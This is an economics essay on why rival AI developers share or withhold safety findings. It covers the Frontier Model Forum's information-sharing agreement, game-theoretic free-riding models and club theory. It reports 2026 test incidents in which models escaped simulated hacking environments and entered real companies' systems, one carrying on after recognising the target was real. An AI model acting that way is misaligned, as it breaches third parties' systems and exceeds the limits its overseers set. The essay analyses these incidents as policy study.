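# Reciprocity, free-riding and club design in safety data exchange among competitors

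## What safety information do rival AI developers exchange, and under what arrangement?

Safety data exchange among competitors is the practice of rival firms telling each other about dangers, failures and defences. Banks, nuclear operators, drug companies and targets of cyberattack have standing arrangements for this, called safety exchanges. Firms use them to share safety findings, which are incidents, vulnerabilities, test results, defences that worked, and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). A finding can protect every firm that hears of it, but the firm that shares it bears the burden, so each firm would rather receive findings than give them. Since March 2025, six large AI developers have had their own exchange, run through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit.

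In the summer of 2026, several of those six had safety information worth sharing. Developers use simulated networks to test how well a new model can break into computer systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then began reviewing its own test records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it published on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a version of its Claude model had entered the systems of a real organisation, and the earliest cases dated from April. Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August, as Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model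 had entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

The same contractor, the testing firm Irregular, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests. OpenAI has acknowledged a separate incident with Irregular, described in The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

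Google knew about the incident for about seven weeks before disclosing it publicly. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin, for *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), that Irregular had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Google went public only after The Wall Street Journal made inquiries, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google said the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised its mistake. It did inform the three companies and federal authorities. The developers' private communications during those weeks are not public, so it is unclear whether or when Google briefed its competitors.

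Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until the July review. Nobody appears, then, to have been hiding the fault between April and late July, and any question about withholding concerns only what happened afterwards.

### Public goods, club goods, spillovers and free-riding

Anthropic's post is close to a textbook public good, something that many can use at once and that nobody can keep others from using. Any developer with a similar test set-up could read it on 30 July and check its own records without reducing what Anthropic knew. If Anthropic had told only the other members of an association, the same finding would have been a club good, which many can use at once but members can keep from outsiders. The holder of a finding chooses whether to share it with everyone, only with members, or with nobody.

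A spillover is the gain or loss that one firm's safety causes to other firms. The gains in this case are unusually easy to trace. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, which exposed a fault in a set-up that competitors were also using. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted by mid-August, describes how the firm disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs after working with one customer on the issue. It does not name the customer, but the sequence of dates points to Anthropic. If the customer was Anthropic, its competitors got a repaired test, and probably the news of their own incidents, from work that Anthropic paid for.

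There were losses too. In a story The Straits Times ran as *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Reuters judged that the breaches would probably intensify US government efforts on AI safety, which would affect every developer, including any that had tested without mishap. The firms seem aware of this. Anthropic ended its post by listing how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and Irregular insisted that the later disclosures were not materially separate from the first.

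Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing less than one could. For example, a developer would be free-riding if it read Anthropic's post, found the same problem in its own records, fixed its tests and told no one. It would get the full benefit of Anthropic's work without any of the press coverage.

Google's conduct resembles this from the outside, but the charge is hard to support. Irregular had told its customers about the fault directly, so they did not need a warning from Google. And if Google shared its findings with other developers in confidence, it did contribute to the club, and the complaint would instead be that it withheld them from the public.

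Still, beyond the fault itself, Google's incidents offered some evidence on whether more advanced models behave better, a question that matters to every developer. Anthropic's oldest model had carried on after recognising that its target was real, and its newest had stopped. Anthropic thought this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were too few to be confident. Google had three more cases, and by its own account the model stopped in all of them. These cases added only a little evidence, but they were missing from the public discussion in August.

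### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The six members of the Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the developers in the summer's incidents are therefore inside the same club. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, belongs. The Forum dates from July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. A firm that wants to join must, among other things, show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, the first of three membership criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.)

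The Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety and security information. The Forum spent about a year drafting it, working with members' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. It had also tested the idea on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its systems, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other firms to be among those notified. The announcement and the Forum's later updates on the exchange name only Anthropic and OpenAI as sources of particular material.

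The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, the planting of corrupt material in what a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. A member might pass on the identity of a suspected attacker, a route of attack, or technical traces by which others could recognise it.
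- Capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

The third category is the sensitive one for competitors, because a report that a model can now do something dangerous also reveals that it can do something new. The Forum now calls this category capabilities of concern, but the announcement's opening line uses the broader phrase "capability advances". Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

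Eleven months later, on 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum gave its first account of results in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds the agreement covers, and mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce shared materials on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends, including guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. This second use may prove more durable, because a common dataset remains useful after any particular jailbreak has stopped working.

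The Forum also announced in February that it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it again described this expansion as work in progress. No results from such a pilot have appeared since. The Forum's more recent release, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, does not mention one, but this is weak evidence either way because the release covers a different topic.

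The rating framework scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capability, how easily someone could deploy it and how easily someone could discover it. The Forum says that without a common scale, organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend effort on minor ones first. Such a scale would also let members compare their contributions. Any rule on contributions would need something like it, because one serious jailbreak is worth more than many trivial ones. Version 1.0 is preliminary, and the Forum has yet to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

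### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) separates three activities. The distinction is useful, even though the Forum has an interest in drawing it, because people often use "sharing" and "reporting" interchangeably.

Information sharing is the continuing, multidirectional exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust, and participants share in anticipation of future risks. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a government body that a particular event has occurred. A defined threshold triggers the report, and the law usually requires it, though a firm can also report voluntarily. Incident response is the work of containing an event and recovering from it, under time pressure and mostly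 inside the affected firm.

The summer's events included responding, reporting and something close to sharing. Anthropic was responding when it halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and contacted the affected organisations. Google was reporting when it notified federal authorities, whether or not any law required it to. Anthropic's advice to other developers to search their own records comes nearest to sharing, though Anthropic addressed it to everyone rather than to a club.

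The agreement does not clearly cover the finding that a contractor's supposedly sealed tests were open to the internet. The Forum says in its brief that near misses and minor precursor events, which fall below the threshold for formal reports, are generally better suited to voluntary sharing, which would make its own exchange the natural channel. But the agreement's three categories are flaws in models, attacks on models and dangerous abilities of models, and on a plain reading a fault in a contractor's test network is none of these. A willing member could probably report it under the first category, or treat the models' conduct as a matter of autonomy under the third, but a reluctant member could argue that the agreement did not cover it and stay silent.

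Irregular was also the one party that could see the pattern across several developers, but it is not a member of the Forum. Established exchanges often give this view across members to a data steward, a third party that receives members' data, checks and anonymises it, and passes on what the rules allow. Irregular had the data but no such rules, at least none that it has described. When The Record asked in August whether other clients had had the same problem, an Irregular spokesperson declined to give details. The firm later said that it had already notified the relevant developers by then, and Google had not yet said anything publicly. Irregular called for clearer ways to coordinate across organisations and a pre-arranged framework for sharing evidence such as model transcripts. It wrote this well over a year after the Forum's agreement, about a problem that affected four of the Forum's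 six members. Either the exchange did not work for this kind of finding, or Irregular could not see that it had.

### What is not public

The Frontier Model Forum has not published the text of its agreement, and its *Publications* page, with entries up to the end of July 2026, includes no statistics on the exchange. So outsiders do not know how many findings members have shared, how often, or which members supplied them. In its May brief, the Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements across member firms, but it gives no figures and describes no particular improvement.

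These claims may well be true, but they don't show how much each firm contributes. The Forum could truthfully make them whether six firms each contributed regularly or two supplied nearly all the information and the other four mostly received it.

There are good reasons to keep much of this material secret. A working jailbreak is dangerous in the wrong hands, and firms will be less candid if they expect the press to report their admissions. The Forum warns in its brief that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. An industry body has an interest in saying so, but the fear of liability, at least, is easy to believe. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action.

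Those reasons do not apply to simple counts. Publishing the number of members that contributed anything in a given year would not reveal a jailbreak or identify a firm. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, urged Congress in June to favour "signal rather than volume" (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He is right that the number of items shared would be a poor measure of an exchange's worth, but that objection is weaker against a count of contributors.

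The membership rules matter most for free-riding, but they are the least visible part of the arrangement. Meserole describes it as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" to which all members are party. The word "voluntary" suggests that signing creates no duty to supply any particular finding, though the unpublished text could contain a minimum. The Forum has not described any minimum contribution required to keep membership, any audit of what members hold back, or any penalty for a member that only receives. Outsiders can establish that six competitors have a confidential channel and say they use it, but not whether the others would notice if a member shared nothing, or whether that member would lose access.

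## Why does a firm gain more from receiving a safety finding than from giving one?

A firm that receives a safety finding can use it to fix its own systems. A firm that gives one has usually made the fix already, so passing the finding on does little for its own protection. Doing so has four main costs:

- Legal exposure. A written account of a failure may later help someone who sues the firm or investigates it.
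- Reputation, especially if the account leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, describe a case from January 2003, when the software firm NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, of passing its reports to third parties. NGSS eventually cut ties with the centre.
- Staff time. Engineers have to write the finding up and lawyers have to clear it. The cost of making the finding doesn't count here, because the firm bears that whether or not it shares.
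- Help to rivals. A rival that avoids an accident, or the work of looking for a fault, has more money and time for competing.

The giver also benefits in two ways. If its warning prevents an accident at another firm, it avoids its share of the damage the accident would have done to the whole industry. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, notes that sharing can make the whole system more stable where firms depend heavily on one another, and that individual firms may not fully account for this gain. The giver can also earn credit with its peers, who may be more willing to warn a firm that has warned them. This credit builds up only where members can see who gave what, so a steward that hides the source of a finding protects the giver's reputation but also takes away some of the giver's reward.

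### A game with six firms

Suppose that six equal firms each make one safety finding a year. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Each time a firm receives a finding, it gains 3 because it can prevent an accident of its own, and the other firms each gain 0.5 because that accident would have hurt them too. Passing a finding to all five rivals costs the giver 6 in total.

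A firm that gives a finding to its five rivals gains 0.5 from each copy, or 2.5 in total, and pays 6, so it ends up 3.5 worse off. Each rival gains 3 from its own copy and 0.5 from each of the other four, or 5 in total. The six firms together gain 27.5 at a cost of 6, but the firm that pays gets only 2.5 of that gain.

Over a year, a firm's result depends on its own choice and on how many of the other five give:

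| Other firms that give | Result if the firm gives | Result if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 0 | −3.5 | 0 |

Each firm gets 21.5 if all six give and 0 if none do. A firm that withholds alone gets 25, and the others get 16.5 each. Withholding is better by 3.5 in every row, so six firms that each look after themselves all withhold and get 0 instead of 21.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all cooperated.

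The recipient's gain of 3 does not affect the giver's decision. Even if each finding were worth 30 to the firm that received it, the giver would still compare 2.5 with 6 and withhold it. So a finding's importance to rivals is not, by itself, a reason to expect a firm to share it.

The dilemma disappears if giving costs less than 2.5, because a firm then gains by giving, whatever the others do. If the cost stays at 6, the dilemma disappears when each accident prevented elsewhere is worth more than 1.2 to the giver, since five times 1.2 is 6, or when credit with peers, which the game leaves out, is worth more than 3.5. It also disappears if giving costs more than 27.5, because the group would then do better if no one gave. The game covers a single year, whereas firms that deal with each other for many years can also punish a firm that withholds findings.

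A firm may share findings freely when it has little to lose and hold back the embarrassing ones. Firms can therefore exchange many findings while the dilemma remains for those that matter most.

### Security spending and the recipient's response

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) reaches the more pessimistic result that firms have reason to withhold information even when sharing it costs nothing. In its model, two firms each choose how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share with the other. A firm's chance of a breach falls with its own spending and with the knowledge it receives. Each firm tries to minimise its spending plus its expected loss from breaches. The model has no rivalry and no spillover from accidents, so a breach at one firm neither helps nor harms the other.

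In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge received perfectly replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend $10 alone. If each shares half of what it learns, each needs to spend only $6.67, because it receives the remaining $3.33 worth of knowledge from the other. Both are as safe as before and spend a third less.

Now one firm stops sharing. Its partner receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. The firm that stopped still benefits from half of that effort, so it needs to spend only 5, down from 6.67. It saves because its partner spends more. The partner gains nothing by continuing to share, and if both stop, both spend 10 again.

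Gordon and colleagues conclude that no sharing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither firm would want to change alone. Strictly, a firm whose partner shares nothing is indifferent between sharing and not sharing, because sharing is costless in the model. Any of the four costs listed above would make it prefer not to share.

They also found that enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total costs, though it doesn't always make the firm safer. In one numerical example, a firm that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off because the saving exceeds the extra expected loss, but a public that cares about breaches might not be better off.

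All of this depends on recipients spending less on their own safety work. Gordon and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which information raises the value of a firm's own spending, only in a footnote, and call it unrealistic. An exchange in the summer of 2026 suggests that it can happen. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its test records, and everyone, including OpenAI, received the results. In the model, a response like this would give a firm a reason to share.

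How much more a firm gains from receiving a finding than from giving one probably depends on the kind of finding. A finished defence saves the recipient work it would have done itself, while a warning tends to create new work. If this were the only consideration, a firm should prefer sharing warnings to sharing defences. But warnings are often accounts of the firm's own failures, and sharing those does the most damage to its reputation and adds the most to its legal exposure.

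As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues proposed that the exchange charge each member for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses expected under ideal behaviour. Each firm would then count the whole industry's losses as its own and would choose to share. But in the version they analysed, the exchange has to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk. These conditions would be hard to meet among banks or software companies, and harder among AI developers, who have no record of the worst kinds of accident from which to estimate losses.

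Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion because their model includes customers. Two firms sell competing products. Each chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then sets its price. Sharing can drive customers away if news of a firm's breaches leaks. But customers who know the firms cooperate trust the products more, which raises demand.

When one firm shares, the extra demand goes to its rival, but the sharing firm also gains because the rival raises its price, which lets the sharing firm raise its own. If losses from leaks are small when firms share little and large when they share everything, the two firms settle on sharing some of their information but not all of it. They share more when their products are closer substitutes, because relief from price competition is then worth more. Larger firms also share more, because they earn the gain on more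 sales.

Even so, the firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, which is itself less than would be best for society. If the effect on demand is negative, they share nothing. The incentive to share also weakens when security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, which lets the rival cut its price.

This mechanism probably does little for the AI developers' exchange at present, because it works only if customers know how much each firm shares, and the Forum doesn't publish those figures. Customers who know only that the exchange exists will trust a member that shares nothing as much as one that shares a lot.

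### When rivals pool what they know about the market

Older research examines whether firms in an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, would exchange information about demand or costs. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) models firms that each receive a private signal of how strong demand will be, decide how much of it to reveal, and then choose how much to produce. In the only equilibrium, no firm reveals anything, however closely the signals match. A rival that learns demand is strong will produce more, which lowers the price for everyone.

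According to Kirby (1988), Xavier Vives showed in 1984 that for two firms the answer depends on whether they compete on price or output, whether their goods are substitutes or complements, and how different the goods are. When firms with substitute goods compete on output, pooling information may raise their expected profits without being self-enforcing. The six-firm game has the same structure, because every firm gains from the pool but can gain further by withholding its own contribution.

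Raith (1996) brought nearly all of these models into one framework. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, describe the two effects behind his results. A firm always raises its expected profit by telling rivals about its own circumstances. Telling rivals about their circumstances helps the firm when the firms' choices move together, as prices usually do, and hurts it when one firm's expansion makes the others cut back, as with output.

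A firm should therefore disclose if its circumstances are unrelated to its rivals', or if every firm already knows its own circumstances exactly. If all firms face the same unknown conditions, it should disclose when they compete on price and conceal when they compete on output.

These results concern a firm that receives the others' information whether or not it gives its own. Currarini and Feri contrast this with a quid pro quo contract, under which a firm that refuses to disclose its information also loses access to the others', as in lenders' credit bureaus. Pooling under this contract is profitable whenever unconditional disclosure is, and in some cases where it isn't. For firms that set output and face the same unknown demand, the condition for profitable pooling is that ε/δ is less than 2/(n + 1). Here n is the number of firms, and ε/δ is the effect of a rival's output on a firm's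 price divided by the effect of the firm's own output. This ratio equals 1 for identical products. The limit is 0.67 with two firms and 0.29 with six, so a six-firm pool is profitable only if the products are quite different.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to safety. Several developers face the same fault in a contractor's tests, but knowing about it changes a firm's chance of an accident and does not directly affect how much the firm should produce. The useful lesson is that belonging to a pool and contributing to it have separate values, which a contract can tie together. In the six-firm game, a firm that had to choose between everyone sharing and no one sharing would choose everyone sharing, for a payoff of 21.5 rather than 0.

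### Shared hazard among AI developers

AI developers may differ from firms in other industries in how much one firm's accident harms the rest. If a catastrophe at one developer would ruin them all, the spillover is as large as the direct loss. In the six-firm game, this would make each finding a firm receives worth 3 to all six firms, including the giver. Giving a finding to the other five firms would then return 15 to the giver, which is only a sixth of the total benefit of 90 but still more than the cost of 6.

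*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) analyzes a related problem about speed. Several AI labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Faster research raises the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe may occur, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to earn. If there are N equal labs, each considers only its own potential loss and so ignores all but 1/N of the harm from the hazard it adds.

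Gan measures the effect by how much a month's delay must reduce the industry's cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. For small values, cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe. In an illustrative case with three labs, labs following a common rule that maximised their joint earnings would accept the delay for a fall of 0.25 per cent. A lab choosing for itself, with no race to win, would require 0.75 per cent, because it counts only a third of the danger. If arriving earlier also improves its chance of commercial leadership, it would require 8.3 per cent.

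On these numbers, the race matters far more than the neglected share of the danger. But Gan chose the strength of the race so that labs would devote half their computing power to research, and acknowledges that this choice largely determines the result. The result also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the race first closes about 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. If the neglected danger is removed first, the race accounts for only about 39 per cent of the gap.

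The model does not include the exchange of safety findings, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. Competition for leadership would presumably add to the giver's disadvantage, since a rival that has solved a safety problem can release its next model sooner. Gan examines what happens when safety research becomes more productive at every lab, which is roughly what a good exchange would achieve. The labs respond by speeding up, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain. Like the firms that cut their security budgets, they use some of the benefit for something other than safety. A developer that helps a rival should therefore expect less protection in return than the finding could provide.

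### Sharing signs of model copying

The theory suggests that competitors will share most readily when they lose little by giving and each gains from the others' defences. Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help each other detect unauthorised copying of their models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The copying works by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, often for much less than building one from scratch.

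Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* relies largely on unnamed sources, though OpenAI confirmed its own involvement. One of those sources said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. This complaint was about a free-rider outside the club, which gave the members a common adversary.

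The giver's costs look low on most counts. A developer that reports suspicious use of its model is reporting something done to it, so it doesn't have to admit a failure of its own. It can describe the signs of copying while revealing little about how it built the model. It also benefits directly from helping a rival defend itself, because a cheap imitation of any leading model takes customers from all the leading developers. If the cost of giving a finding in the six-firm game were 1 instead of 6, the giver would come out 1.5 ahead without any rule compelling it to share.

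Hindustan Times reports that the companies still limited their sharing because they were unsure what competition law allowed. That also fits the theory, since they shared less where giving a finding carried a legal risk.

The case is still a weak test. The firms may have been responding to the government as much as to their own costs, since the Trump administration had signalled that it was open to such sharing and its 2025 AI Action Plan had called for an information-sharing centre partly for this purpose. The reports also don't show how much each firm gave or that the sharing worked. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) described growing concern about copying. Direct attempts may be simple enough to stop, Martindale wrote, but copiers can also buy conversations from third parties. Such purchases presumably leave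 fewer signs for developers to exchange.

A harder test would be whether the same firms share findings about their own failures. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on AI safety for several weeks (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). This work probably began after the July disclosures, when each developer had fresh reason to fear the effects of another's accident. In the game, a large enough rise in that fear makes giving worthwhile even at a cost of 6. But it is not publicly known whether the three companies have exchanged accounts of their own failures or only information they lose little by giving.

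## When is a closed club better than telling everyone or telling no one?

The number of firms was fixed in the six-firm game. In practice, a firm with a safety finding can choose whom to tell, and the members of an exchange can choose whom to admit. Analyses of how members are chosen usually start from club theory, which economists first applied to swimming pools.

### Buchanan's theory of clubs

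*An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) addresses goods that fall between private goods, which one person or family uses alone, and pure public goods, which any number of people can use. A swimming pool is one example. A family that can't afford its own pool can share one, and each new member lowers everyone's fees but makes the pool more crowded. The club has reached its best size when, for the existing members, the extra crowding from one more member would just offset the savings in fees.

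A textbook chapter, *Club goods and local public goods*, puts this compactly. A member with income M spends x on private goods and shares a pool of size G with a club of n members. The pool costs C(G), which the members split equally, so M = x + C(G)/n. The member's well-being is U(x, G, n), and U with a subscript means the change in well-being from a little more of that item. The best choice of G and n meets two conditions:

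- Provision: U_G/U_x = C′(G)/n. The members enlarge the pool until the last bit of extra size is worth to each of them exactly their share of its cost.
- Membership: U_n/U_x = −C(G)/n². They admit people until the crowding from one more member cancels the saving on each member's fee.

For example, if 20 members share a swimming pool that costs $10,000 a year, each pays $500. A 21st member would cut the fee to about $476, so the 20 should admit that person if each of them would pay less than $24 a year to avoid the extra crowding. They have to choose the pool's size and the number of members together, because a larger pool holds more people and extra members help pay for a larger one.

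In Buchanan's simple version, identical members use the pool equally. The later theory in Cornes and Sandler's *The Theory of Externalities, Public Goods, and Club Goods* adds a third decision, how much each member uses the good. The club charges a toll for each visit equal to the cost of the crowding and wear that the visit causes. Heavy users pay more in total, so people with different needs can share one club.

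The burden a member of a safety exchange puts on the others depends on how well it guards what it reads and how closely it competes with them. Reading a finding a second time doesn't add to that burden, so charging members by the visit wouldn't be useful.

### What crowding means for information

A finding is not used up when someone reads it. On that basis alone, Buchanan's theory would count against any closed exchange, since he concluded that any group of limited size is too small for a pure public good. The case for exclusion therefore rests on leaks, lost trust and help given to rivals, all of which grow with membership.

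The risk of a leak rises quickly as a club adds members. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 11 per cent with six members and 64 per cent with fifty.

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security firms early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can prepare defences. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, members received notices about a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. Attackers were exploiting SharePoint servers as early as 7 July. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro thought it most likely that someone in the programme had used the information, though this was his inference.

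After investigating a possible leak, Microsoft restricted early warnings about flaws for firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include Chinese firms (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025).

Trust can decline even if nothing leaks. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, explains that Buchanan expected people in small groups to cooperate more, because each adapts to what the others do and expects them to do the same. In a large group, each person assumes that their conduct won't influence anyone else, so they have less reason to contribute. Six developers are few enough to behave like a small group, but only if they can see what the others contribute.

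Help to rivals is harder to count as a cost of admitting a newcomer, which was competing with the members before it joined.

### The best size for members and the best size overall

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every member contributes one finding a year and gains 3 from each finding it receives, as in the six-firm game, but that crowding reduces each member's gain by 0.4 times the square of the number of other members. The reduction grows with the square because each newcomer adds both a finding that could leak and a place from which every finding could leak. Leaving spillovers aside for now, each of n members has a net gain of 3(n − 1) − 0.4(n − 1)².

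| Members | Gain per member | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 28.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 25.2 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| 9 | −1.6 | −14.4 |

Each member gains most in a club of five, but the total gain is highest with six. A sixth firm would gain 5.0 by joining and reduce the gains of the existing five by 0.6 each, or 3.0 together. They would turn it away even though it would gain more than they would lose. With nine members, each firm would do better with no exchange.

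An entry fee could solve the problem. The sixth firm could pay the others 3.0 and still gain 2.0. A seventh firm could not pay a large enough fee, because it would gain only 3.6 from joining and the first six would lose 8.4 in total.

*Public Goods & Club Goods* (McNutt, 1998) describes a long dispute over the right size for a club. Yew-Kwang Ng objected that Buchanan had maximised the average member's net benefit when he should have maximised the total. Under Ng's rule, a club admits anyone whose benefit exceeds the total loss they cause the other members. Elhanan Helpman and Arye Hillman replied that Buchanan and Ng were solving different problems.

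Whether a closed club is better depends largely on whether the firms left out can form their own. Ten identical firms would do best in two clubs of five, with a total gain of 56, compared with 51.6 for a club of six and a club of four. With only six firms, a club of five leaves one alone and forgoes a gain of 2. Frontier AI looks more like the six-firm case. A developer such as xAI would struggle to find four similar firms outside the Forum, though several Chinese developers could in principle form their own club.

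### Why lenders' clubs stop growing

Credit bureaus, through which lenders share borrowers' repayment records, offer some evidence on whether real clubs stay too small. *Information Sharing and Information Acquisition* (Karapetyan and Stacescu, 2011), a working paper from Norway's central bank, compares bureaus owned jointly by lenders with bureaus owned by outside companies.

In the model, equal banks lend over two periods to borrowers they can't at first tell apart. Good borrowers always repay, while bad ones may repay by luck in the first period but never repay in the second. Each borrower takes loans from several banks, and after the first period each bank knows only whether the borrower repaid that bank's loan.

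If some banks form a consortium and pool their records, each learns which borrowers defaulted on other members and can turn those borrowers away. But good borrowers, who previously could borrow only from the few banks that knew them, can now borrow from any member. The members compete to lend to them, which lowers interest rates.

When the consortium is small, its members gain more from the information a new bank brings than they lose to the added competition. Beyond some size, another bank lowers every member's profit. Under a wide range of assumptions, the consortium reaches that size before all banks have joined, so the members block further entry. Outside banks want to join more as the consortium expands, because they lose borrowers to it. But once there are many members, an outsider can't afford to compensate them all, as with the seventh firm in the table.

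Collusion tightens the limit because a large cartel is harder to sustain. If members agree to keep interest rates high, each gains more by undercutting the rest as the group grows. If the banking system is very fragmented, sharing can leave even the members with lower profits than if they had told no one.

An outside company has different incentives because it earns money by selling access to the records, which become more valuable with each bank that joins. If there is only one such company, the model predicts that every bank will join. If several compete for the banks' business, each has to offer the arrangement that members like best, and coverage falls to the consortium's level. Banks also have to trust the company, because it could secretly give one of them everyone's records in return for a share of the profits.

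The data fit the main prediction. Across 71 countries with private bureaus, bureaus owned by lenders cover 26 per cent of borrowers on average, and those owned by outside companies cover 48 per cent. The gap is still about 23 percentage points after Karapetyan and Stacescu allow for differences in institutions, the banking system and creditors' rights. But the countries may differ in other ways that affect both ownership and coverage. Bureaus owned by outside companies also fall well short of full coverage, so ownership is not the only obstacle.

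The Forum resembles a lender-owned bureau because the firms that share the information also belong to the body that runs the exchange. But the pressure to stay small should be weaker, because rivals can learn from a credit record which customers are worth taking, while most safety findings contain nothing about customers. The model also assumes equal banks. Karapetyan and Stacescu note that in reality large banks may be very unwilling to share with small ones, and AI developers are unequal too.

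### When an excluded firm has an accident

A developer that misses a warning may have an accident that hurts the club's members, whereas someone kept out of a swimming pool does the swimmers no harm. The table left out this difference, which is the main one between safety and a swimming pool.

In the six-firm game, each finding that one firm receives is worth 0.5 to every other firm. In a club of n, each of a member's n − 1 partners receives n − 1 findings, so this spillover adds 0.5(n − 1)² to the member's gain, more than the 0.4(n − 1)² lost to crowding. Each member then gains 3(n − 1) + 0.1(n − 1)², which rises with every new member, so the club has no reason to exclude anyone who contributes.

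Smaller spillovers also raise the best club size for members, from five to six at a spillover of 0.1 and to eight or nine at 0.2.

The spillover could also be negative if a rival's accident mostly sends its customers to club members, who would then lose by preventing it. With a spillover of −0.1, the best club size falls to four. A minor, embarrassing failure might well have this effect, but a serious accident is more likely to bring new regulation or public distrust on every developer. The argument for exclusion is therefore weakest for findings about the worst accidents.

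A newcomer that contributes nothing, by contrast, can leave existing members worse off. Suppose a sixth firm receives all five findings, shares none of its own and adds as much crowding as a full member. Each existing member gains 2.5 from the newcomer's greater safety but loses 3.6 to crowding, a net loss of 1.1. Members could reasonably exclude such a firm on these numbers, or one that was unusually likely to leak, if competition law allowed it.

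### Closed, delayed or open, by kind of finding

Members can keep some findings inside the club, release others to everyone after a delay and publish the rest at once.

| Finding | Closed sharing | Sharing with a delay | Open publication |
|---|---|---|---|
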